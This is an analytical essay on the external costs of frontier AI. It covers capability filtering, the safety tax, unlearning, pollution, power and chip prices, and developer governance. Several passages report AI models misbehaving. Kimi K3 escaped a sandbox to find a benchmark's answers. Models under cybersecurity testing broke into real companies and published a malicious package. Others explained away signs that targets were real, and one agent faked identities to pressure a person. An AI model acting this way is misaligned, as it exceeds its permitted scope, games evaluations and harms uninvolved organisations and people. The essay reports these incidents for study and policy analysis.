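In October 2026, Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of the same model trained with and without material on cyberattacks. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, across "hundreds of downstream domains". According to Maier's summary of the company's security findings, the ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data and to security exercises among the tasks it rewarded the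 model for solving. It removed both before releasing the model and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the decision in the context of growing fears of AI-assisted hacking.

Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The older Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

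Further training had therefore added 57.2 percentage points to the hacking score, and removing the cyberattack material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The most likely explanation is that most of the skill came from learning to program well. Maier concluded that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This is slightly overstated because the original training mix included security exercises, although the model kept most of the gain without them.

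The comparison may make the skill look less separable than it is, for two reasons. First, Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, so the filtered model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more. Second, the scores are close to the top of the scale, so a harder test might show a wider gap. Even on this test, the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The choice of test also matters for Kimi K3 itself. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that when government agencies tried it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it fully exploited none of them, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20.

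The released model was still very good at ordinary programming after Moonshot removed the cyberattack material. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on realistic programming tasks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. Measuring how much programming ability the removal sacrificed would require a score for a version that kept the material, and neither Maier nor Constantin gives one. The loss may have been very small, but the removal also reduced the danger only slightly.

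Moonshot defended the release by comparing the model with what was already available. It did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. On those figures, releasing the 90.5% version would have given attackers a more capable open model than they already had, while releasing the 81% version did not. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

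This argument is reasonable when applied to the danger one release adds, but it is less reassuring about the total danger, since every developer can point to a slightly more capable rival. Closed models also come with monitoring and other safeguards, so an open model with a lower score may still be more useful to a criminal. The agencies that tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as warning that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

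### Bad dispositions and the safety tax

Unlike hacking skill, deception and recklessness are traits that hardly any customer wants in an AI. A firm that buys an AI accountant gains nothing if the AI lies about the accounts. These dispositions should therefore be the easiest danger to separate from the benefits, provided that the developer can detect them and train them away without damaging something else.

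Researchers call that damage the safety tax. If $A$ is a model's average accuracy on tests of general ability, then

$$T = A_{before} - A_{after},$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the safety training. A developer cares about $T$ because a less capable model earns less, so the safety tax is one part of the avoidance cost.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model to refuse harmful requests affects its reasoning. They used a model with 7 billion parameters that works through problems in writing before it answers. Before the training, its average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge was 57.8%. They trained it on three published sets of examples in turn. Each time, its average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to more than 98%, but its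 accuracy on the other four tests fell sharply. With two of the sets, it fell well below the 40.2% scored by an ordinary model of the same size.

Xie and colleagues suspected that the cause was training on published answers that other models had written, which forced the model to imitate an unfamiliar way of thinking. They had the model rephrase each example in its own words and then trained it on those versions.

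| Set of safety examples | Accuracy after training on the originals | Safety tax | Accuracy after training on rephrased examples | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 39.3 points | 48.7% | 9.1 points |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 17.1 points | 44.1% | 13.7 points |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 36.7 points | 42.3% | 15.5 points |

Average safety scores stayed above 96% in all three cases. In a further experiment, only ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, which suggests that it could already recognise them and that training mostly activated that ability. If so, much of the safety tax comes from clumsy training rather than from safety itself.

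Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, identified a second cause. The first few words of a model's answer largely determine whether it refuses. Ordinary training gives every word of an example equal weight, so it changes much of the model's behaviour to correct a small part. In their alternative, the model writes its own answers, and a frozen copy with extra safety instructions supplies a correction at each word. Where the two agree, almost nothing changes. Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples, with the largest gains in the smaller models.

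The safety tax therefore exists but is shrinking, at least for models of this size. The figures may not apply to frontier developers, which have more data and can train for safety and ability together. These figures also depend on how one measures safety. On a separate test, the model trained on R1-ACT still produced harmful content in 40% of its answers, and rephrasing the examples did not change that rate.

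All of these tests concern refusal, which is only one disposition. A researcher can test for refusal by sending a model a harmful request and reading the answer, but a deceptive model may pass every such test and still mislead its user about something else. Recklessness can also look like diligence until the model oversteps. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Training that rewards a model for completing difficult tasks could encourage both this behaviour and the persistence that customers pay for. A low safety tax on refusal is weak evidence that the tax would also be low for removing this behaviour while keeping the persistence.

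### Why removing something after training harms its neighbours

Developers have to filter training data before they train the model. A developer that discovers dangerous knowledge in a finished model would prefer to remove only that knowledge, a process researchers call unlearning. The usual methods train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted subject. They tend to worsen its performance on related subjects too, and the dangerous knowledge often comes back.

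Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, attributes the spillover to how models store what they learn. Checking that a patch has fixed a security flaw and exploiting the same flaw involve almost the same vocabulary. The early and middle layers represent the two tasks in much the same way, and the difference appears mainly in the later layers. A model also stores more concepts than it has separate places for, so a single parameter contributes to many of them. Changing that parameter to damage one use will affect others.

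Some simple algebra makes the problem clearer. Each layer receives a list of numbers $h$ that represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a table of weights $W$. Unlearning adds a change $\Delta W$ to the weights, so the layer's output for a harmless question $h_b$ shifts by $\Delta W h_b$. When harmless and hazardous questions have similar values of $h$, a change that disrupts one is likely to disrupt the other. Ronchetti's remedy is to run harmless questions from the neighbouring subject through the model and find the main directions, $V$, in which their values of $h$ lie. The method then changes the weights only in ways that ignore those directions:

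$$P = I - VV^{T}, \qquad (\Delta W P)\,h_b = 0 \ \text{ for any } h_b \text{ along } V.$$

The protected directions took up only about 8% of those available in the layers Ronchetti edited, which left plenty of room for changes. On one model with 4 billion parameters, compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. On another model, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version of the method, which edits the weights without further training, barely lowered one model's score on questions about cyberattacks, from 41.1% to 39.1%.

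Unlearning can therefore spare related harmless knowledge, but it may then leave much of the dangerous knowledge in place. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of harmless question that the developer thought to include. Ordinary unlearning lost half its effect within 30 steps of further training. Ronchetti's versions resisted for all 100 steps of the test, but that test was much shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues ran.

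Rathi and Radford concluded that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. A developer that wants a model without certain knowledge will usually do better to decide before pretraining what to leave out, when the developer knows least about what the finished model will be able to do.

### A filtered model for the public and a full one for vetted users

Filtering out dangerous biology takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, and tests of unrelated subjects don't measure that loss. Filtering may leave a model's knowledge of history and programming intact while still removing biology that has legitimate uses.

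Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique for producing two versions of a model from a single training run. It steers sensitive knowledge into a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete to make a restricted model for the public while keeping the full one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for models that the developer hosts itself. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but the system would let it consult a database of the missing knowledge when working for a trusted user. Filtered models readily use whatever appears in the prompt, which is otherwise a weakness but would be useful here.

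Suppose that the sensitive knowledge is worth $10m a year to legitimate laboratories, and that laboratories accounting for $9m of this would pass a background check. Filtering it out for everyone costs society the full $10m. Offering the full version to laboratories that pass and a filtered version to everyone else costs $1.5m, if the checks cost $500,000 and laboratories that fail them or never apply lose $1m. The scheme works only if the full version stays under the developer's control, because one stolen or leaked copy would put the knowledge back into circulation.

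Restricting access to vetted users would help less with hacking. A developer could reserve its best security model for vetted defenders, but this would be worthwhile only if the public version were much weaker at attacks. When Moonshot tried to remove that ability, the resulting model still succeeded four times out of five. Making the public version much weaker might also remove a good deal of its programming ability, which is what most customers want. Vetting would also tend to exclude small organisations like those in Moonshot's example, whose old code nobody else is checking.

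### What is left to correct after release

Developers can largely separate dangerous knowledge from other capabilities in training, at least in small models, and filtering it out is cheap. When the cost of avoiding the harm is a small fraction of the developer's computing bill plus whatever legitimate users lose, a downstream remedy has to be very cheap to beat it. On present evidence, hacking skill is mostly inseparable from programming skill, so avoiding it could mean building a model that is worse at programming. That would be expensive, and paying people downstream to find and patch flaws may be the better course even if it is expensive too. The economic case for downstream correction is therefore strongest for harms that developers can't avoid cheaply, whether or not the correction works well.

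After release, a developer can still screen requests if it keeps the weights. Screening can account for context that training cannot, such as whether a customer is testing its own systems, although Rathi and Radford note that people find easy ways around it. The developer can therefore correct some misuse of both the model's knowledge and its skill, though imperfectly.

With an open-weight model, it matters whether the person running the copy wants the harm to stop. A hospital whose copy mishandles patients' records has good reason to fix it, and can fine-tune the model or put checks around it. Bad dispositions may therefore remain separable from capability even after open release, if the deployer notices them and has the resources to fix them. A criminal has no reason to fix a copy that helps with crime, and the hospital's safeguards don't affect the criminal's copy. When misuse is deliberate,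 downstream actors cannot remove the ability from copies already in circulation. They can only make the attack harder to carry out or less damaging when it succeeds.

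## What costs have outsiders borne so far?

Outsiders already bear several costs of frontier AI, some of which don't depend on how anyone uses a finished product. Models under test have broken into real companies' computers. People in Memphis live beside gas turbines that power a data centre. AI companies buy so much power and so many memory chips that households may be paying more for electricity and are paying more for phones. Authors whose books developers copied for training and victims of AI-assisted crime have also borne costs. These costs differ in how clearly they trace back to a developer, and in whether they make society as a whole poorer or only transfer money from some people to others.

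### Break-ins during testing

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached the internet during testing and broken into real organisations' systems. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests how well it can hack, to decide what safeguards it needs. In a common version of the test, the model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The developer turns off the public product's filters to measure the model's full ability.

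The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done this while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

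Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, so people even further from the test also had work to do. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with other companies' commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI's models had also used four accounts on other online services, and Fortune (2026) reported that a second technology company, Modal Labs, said the agent had reached it too.

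OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, one of them at a security company. A third broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

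The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. No victim could have run that search, because only the developer has the records. Leaving the people affected to deal with such harms therefore means relying on the developer to look for them and report what it finds.

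Meta's case became public in August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) relays a report that the model changed the internal system of a company that Meta has not named. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only in September, although the contractor that ran the tests said it had notified the developers in late July. Google said it had contacted the companies.

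That contractor, Irregular, had also built the test environments in Meta's case and all four of Anthropic's. Those environments should have been cut off from the internet but were not. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The companies that suffered the break-ins had no part in that arrangement and had not agreed to be targets, though some may have done other business with a developer.

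In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, which supports the suspicion that recklessness is harder to measure and train away than refusal is.

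Preventing most of these break-ins would probably have taken little effort. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. OpenAI's case fits this claim less well, because its test environment had no direct internet access and the models escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI has since tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which is strictly an avoidance cost, though it gave no figure for it.

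An affected company can correct only some of the harm afterwards. It can replace a stolen password and repair the weakness that let the model in, but it cannot take back a copy of its customers' data, and it can do nothing until somebody notices the break-in. Deployers and users could not help because they had no role in the tests, even where the same model was already on sale. A regulator could have helped only by setting rules for the tests.

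Public bodies can also impose this kind of cost. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic and OpenAI models internet access during its own tests, with some safeguards off. One agent invented online identities to pressure a real person to approve malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Because the tests are meant to reveal dangerous abilities before they do damage, the public may still be better off with them, but the person the agent pressured had no more say than Hugging Face did.

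OpenAI and Anthropic helped the affected companies with repairs and arranged for METR, an independent AI evaluator, to review what had happened. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Anthropic's July account mentions payment for the damage. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported in late September that the FBI had announced no investigation and that some lawyers doubted prosecutors could show that a company intended a break-in. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks.

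### Gas turbines in Memphis

The pollution in Memphis closely resembles Pigou's original example of factory smoke. Since 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has run its Colossus data centres there on dozens of methane gas turbines. LeFlore (2026) writes in *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* that most of the turbines had no air-quality permits for about a year. xAI called them temporary and mounted them on wheels, which LeFlore regards as a way around the pollution rules. Environmental lawyers estimated that the turbines could emit more smog-forming nitrogen oxides than the gas-fired power plant across the street. LeFlore works for Better Markets, an advocacy group, and takes the account from *Politico Magazine*.

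Even if the people who breathe this air use xAI's chatbot, that doesn't mean they agreed to live next to its power supply. Their neighbourhood already has the most asthma-related emergency visits in Tennessee, which shows that residents are unusually vulnerable, but not how much illness the turbines have caused. The lawyers estimated what the turbines could emit, which may differ from what they did emit. Putting a price on the damage would take several years of air measurements and health records, which residents seeking compensation would probably have to produce.

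In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. A permit can limit emissions and require cleaner equipment, but it cannot undo harm from pollution that people have already breathed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of turbines would do $6m of damage a year for three years, and that after the first year a regulator imposes rules that prevent three-quarters of the damage from then on. The rules would prevent $4.5m of damage in each of the two remaining years, or $9m of the $18m total, so half of the harm would still occur even though the rules work well.

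Residents can do little about the pollution beyond filtering the air in their homes, staying indoors on bad days, or moving. xAI could have fitted better pollution controls or waited for enough power from the grid. For a developer racing its rivals, the delay may well have been a bigger drawback than the expense.

### Electricity bills

Most data centres take their power from the same grid as everyone else. LeFlore puts the AI infrastructure spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at around $725 billion in 2026, and counts other electricity customers among those paying for the expansion. Those customers' bills could rise or fall, because an electricity bill covers lines and equipment as well as power.

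A hypothetical utility spends $600m a year on its lines and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $60 per megawatt-hour for the lines. A new data centre then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. If the new lines needed to serve it add only $60m a year to the utility's spending, the charge falls to $55 (660/12), and every household saves money. If they add $240m a year, the charge rises to $70 (840/12). The data centre then pays $140m of the added $240m, and the other customers pay the remaining $100m, which adds $100 a year to the bill of a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours.

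There is evidence that growing demand for electricity can either limit or raise prices for other customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, presumably because more customers were sharing the fixed costs. But most of the AI building boom came later, when spare capacity was running out. Also in 2025, the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's capacity costs, which are payments to power plants for being available when needed. Customers eventually pay these costs. The estimate included planned data centres that were not yet running.

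The two findings are compatible because they cover different years and different parts of the bill. Gas prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old lines also push bills up, so a rise near a data centre is weak evidence that the data centre caused it. Data centres also do plenty of work besides AI, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $9.3 billion to frontier developers.

Part of the sum is also a transfer rather than a loss to society, because the owners of existing power plants receive much of what customers pay when scarce capacity becomes more expensive. But new lines and plants are a real cost to society, because building them uses steel and labour that could have gone elsewhere. If other customers pay for lines that only the data centre needs, the data centre's owner has no reason to consider whether the project is worth that expense.

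Households have a contract with their utility but not with the developer, so they cannot negotiate over these costs, though regulators can. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff requiring new data centres served by one large utility to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, even if they use less. Such rules protect other customers from paying for equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, but they do less to address a general shortage of power plants.

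### Memory chips and phones

AI data centres also need large quantities of memory chips, which phones and personal computers use too. The market research company IDC estimated that supply agreements and firm AI orders were taking about half of the available memory capacity. It expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It also forecast about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

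Phone buyers are outsiders who bear a large loss, but it is mainly a pecuniary externality, like the translator's falling rates, because it reaches them through prices. Suppose a phone buyer would pay up to $45 for a chip that sells for $30, but an AI company that values the chip at $60 buys it for $50 instead. The phone buyer loses a bargain worth $15, the chip maker gets $20 more, and the AI company gains $10. Together they are $15 better off because the chip went to the use that people value more. A tax on AI companies to make up for higher phone prices would discourage such exchanges.

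This reasoning assumes that the AI company's bid reflects the value to society of its use of the chip. If running the chip does $20 of pollution damage that the company doesn't pay for, the chip is worth only $40 to society in the data centre, less than the $45 it would be worth in the phone. Developers that don't pay for their pollution can therefore outbid people whose use of the chips is more valuable. The right remedy is still to charge for the pollution, which alone would lower the bid.

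The near-disappearance of cheap phones can hurt some people even if society as a whole is no poorer. A family that cannot afford a phone may lose access to banking or work, while the gain goes to the shareholders of a chip company, so a government may well decide to help the family. Higher prices should encourage manufacturers to expand, although new chip factories take years to build.

### What other people gain

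A fair account of AI's effects on other people has to include the benefits. One is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Sales figures miss most of this surplus because many people use chatbots for free. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) therefore asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to go without generative AI for a month. Users' answers averaged $98, from which the two economists estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024. These answers may be inaccurate, since few people have ever had to make the choice, but the true figure is very probably large and must have risen with use.

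Consumer surplus is not an externality, though, because users are part of the transaction. It corresponds to the $5m that users gained in the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model. The Hugging Face incident did produce an external benefit. OpenAI's models discovered previously unknown flaws in another company's software and OpenAI reported them, so that company's other customers stand to benefit from the repairs. Published research and open weights also benefit outsiders by spreading knowledge.

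Nobody can measure such spillovers precisely, but history suggests they are substantial. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, developers earn much less than they contribute, and Pigou's reasoning would support subsidizing their research. It would not support letting them pollute for free, which rewards companies for burning gas rather than for making discoveries.

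Some popular measures of AI's contribution count spending rather than benefits. LeFlore cites a calculation that AI-related spending accounted for more than half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That spending is the cost of building data centres, and whether they were worth building depends on what people get from them later.

Even a huge total benefit does not justify a particular harm. Let $B$ be the benefit of a project, $d$ the damage from one of its side effects, and $a$ the cost of avoiding that side effect while keeping the project. The project is worth $B-d$ with the harm and $B-a$ without it. The difference is

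$$(B-d)-(B-a)=a-d.$$

A data centre's total benefit doesn't affect whether it should use cleaner equipment, because the benefit is the same either way. Suppose a data centre is worth $500m a year, its turbines do $6m of damage, and cleaner equipment that prevents the damage would cost $2m. Society gets $494m with the dirty turbines and $498m with the cleaner equipment. Somebody who defends the dirty turbines by pointing to the $500m is comparing them with having no data centre, when the real alternative is a data centre with cleaner equipment. Similarly, in the testing incidents, the hacking tests may be well worth running, but their value doesn't justify leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

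The total does matter when the only way to avoid the harm is to give up the project. Then $a$ includes all of $B$, and a large benefit can outweigh a large harm. Defenders of a project have an incentive to describe every harm this way, so it is worth asking each time what a slightly more expensive or slower version would have looked like.

| Cost | Who bore it | Where it arose | Contract with the developer? | What followed |
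|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by models under test | Hugging Face and other organisations, and to a small extent their users | Testing | None covering the test | Notification, help with repairs, tighter controls; a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Turbine pollution in Memphis | Nearby residents | Physical build-out | None as neighbours | Permit for 15 turbines |
| Higher electricity bills (cause disputed) | Other customers on the grid | Physical build-out | Only with their utility | Special tariffs in some places |
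| Dearer phones and computers | Buyers, especially of cheap phones | Physical build-out | None as buyers | Higher prices encourage new chip factories |

The table leaves out low-probability catastrophes because nobody has a defensible estimate of their cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if current practices continued. They considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. A catastrophe could mean more than $100 billion in losses, but multiplying that figure by 21.5% would not give the expected loss, because the category also covers more than a million deaths and has no upper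 limit. The expected loss therefore depends mostly on the worst outcomes, which the experts know least about. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than observed frequencies. Even an exact figure would not make it possible to compensate people killed in a catastrophe, the way a company such as Hugging Face can be compensated after a break-in.

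## Will investors, competition or company charters restrain developers?

xAI could have waited for a grid connection in Memphis, and Anthropic could have checked that its test environments were offline. If developers reliably took such precautions of their own accord, people downstream would have little left to correct. Some people expect shareholders to insist on it, since many of them dislike pollution and crime as much as anyone else does. Others put their hopes in the unusual charters that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted to stop profit from overriding safety. Either kind of restraint also has to survive competition from rivals.

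### Why clean companies turn dirty

Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of publicly traded companies to disregard the harm they do, even when most of their shareholders care about it. Takeover bids cause this drift. The company in their example earns $100 if it is clean, or $150 if it is dirty and does $60 of damage. If it has 100 shares, each with a different owner, and everyone expects the board to stay clean, a share trades at $1.

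A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.10 a share and promises to buy every share offered to him, even if he fails to get a majority. He also says that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining owners at $1.05.

| | Bid fails | Bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sells | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Owner keeps the share | $1.00 | $1.05 |

Selling pays better in both cases. If the bid fails, the owner can buy a share back for $1 and keep the ten cents.

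Conscience hardly affects an owner's decision to sell to the bidder. Take an owner who counts a stranger's loss at nine-tenths of her own. In a vote, she would consider what happens if hers is the deciding vote. The clean policy is then worth $1.00 to her and the dirty one 1.50 − 0.9 × 0.60 = $0.96, so she votes for clean. When the bidder makes an offer, 99 other owners are deciding too. If she thinks there is one chance in a hundred that her share decides the outcome, she counts only about half a cent of damage instead of 54 cents, and she gains at least five cents by selling. The other owners reason the same way, so the bidder gets the company for $110, switches it to the dirty policy and gains $40, while society is $10 worse off. A board that fears such a bid may adopt the dirty policy first to keep its job.

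A rich person with a strong conscience could in principle do the reverse and buy a dirty company to clean it up. She would have to pay at least $150 for a company that will then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales thought nobody would, because everyone who wants the company cleaned up would rather somebody else took the $50 loss. They also assumed that people feel responsible only for decisions they make, so the pollution wouldn't trouble her until she owned the company. As evidence, they cited an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door after learning that a fundraiser might call. The assumption is debatable, because some people buy forests to stop the logging. But even if it is wrong, most bids should be to make clean companies dirty, because those bids make money and bids to clean companies up lose it.

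Hart and Zingales called this unrestricted takeover market "a thing of the past" in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, which removes most of the pressure to sell. Many companies can also use a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase so expensive that the bidder in effect has to win a vote first. Shareholders can then vote against a change that each of them, deciding alone, would have enabled by selling. Hart and Zingales attributed most of the remaining drift to directors and fund managers who, in their view, wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise profit. Martin Shkreli claimed such a duty when his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, but Hart and Zingales argued that he could easily have refused.

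They preferred shareholder votes because a vote can choose either a clean or a dirty policy, whereas takeovers favour the dirty one. But American rules have often kept social questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses, and companies still go to court over which issues shareholders may raise.

### Drift without a takeover

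A hostile bidder cannot buy a company if its founders or a foundation control the votes, so this mechanism applies poorly to the leading AI developers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that these developers will drift toward profit anyway because of their employees and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power, but they paid staff partly in shares and took investment from technology companies that also provide their computing power. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

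Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had no shareholders to answer to. But employees threatened to quit en masse, and Microsoft, which supplied both money and computing, promised them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. The staff had a great deal of money at stake. During the crisis, outside investors considered marking the company's shares down to zero. Three months later, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

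The chapter describes its account of people's motives as speculative. Employees who simply trusted Altman, or thought the board had acted rashly, would have made the same threat. Whatever the employees' reasons, the board could not replace them, so its legal authority was of little use.

The chapter also doubts that a public benefit corporation would have done better. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Courts defer to directors who took care and had no conflict of interest. Directors must consider the interests of someone living next to a data centre, for example, but that person can't sue them for getting the balance wrong. The form therefore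 lets directors restrain the company but does little to make them do so, and directors of ordinary companies already have nearly the same freedom.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom investors did not choose. They accept the usual fear that guardians will give in to commercial pressure, but also worry that people with no money at stake and nobody to answer to may go too far, and may set back their own cause by doing so.

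They found only three companies with such guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the firm selling its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling permanently. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The licence dispute probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the share price of such a large company moves for many reasons.

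Their second example is OpenAI's crisis. The directors, apparently acting partly out of concern for safety, nearly wiped out the investors and then lost their seats. Several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. That is plausible but hard to check, since nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had not fired Altman.

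Their reading of the crisis is compatible with the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's. The board had enough legal power to start a fight, but too little support from staff and suppliers to run the company after winning it. The crisis may also have influenced other founders. Gioino notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati installed guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

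### Who can say no at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action relating to safety or security, and on those matters the directors must ignore investors' interests. This gives the Foundation strong formal power to put outsiders first, but all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would have to block a release also oversee the company planning it. Fried told Gioino that he expects nothing drastic from the present directors and is more concerned about their successors. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to loosen these rules if they lower the price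 of a future share offering.

Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors but has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). That majority has also been fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees now outnumbered the other directors. By 7 October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side and allowed the chief executive to break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

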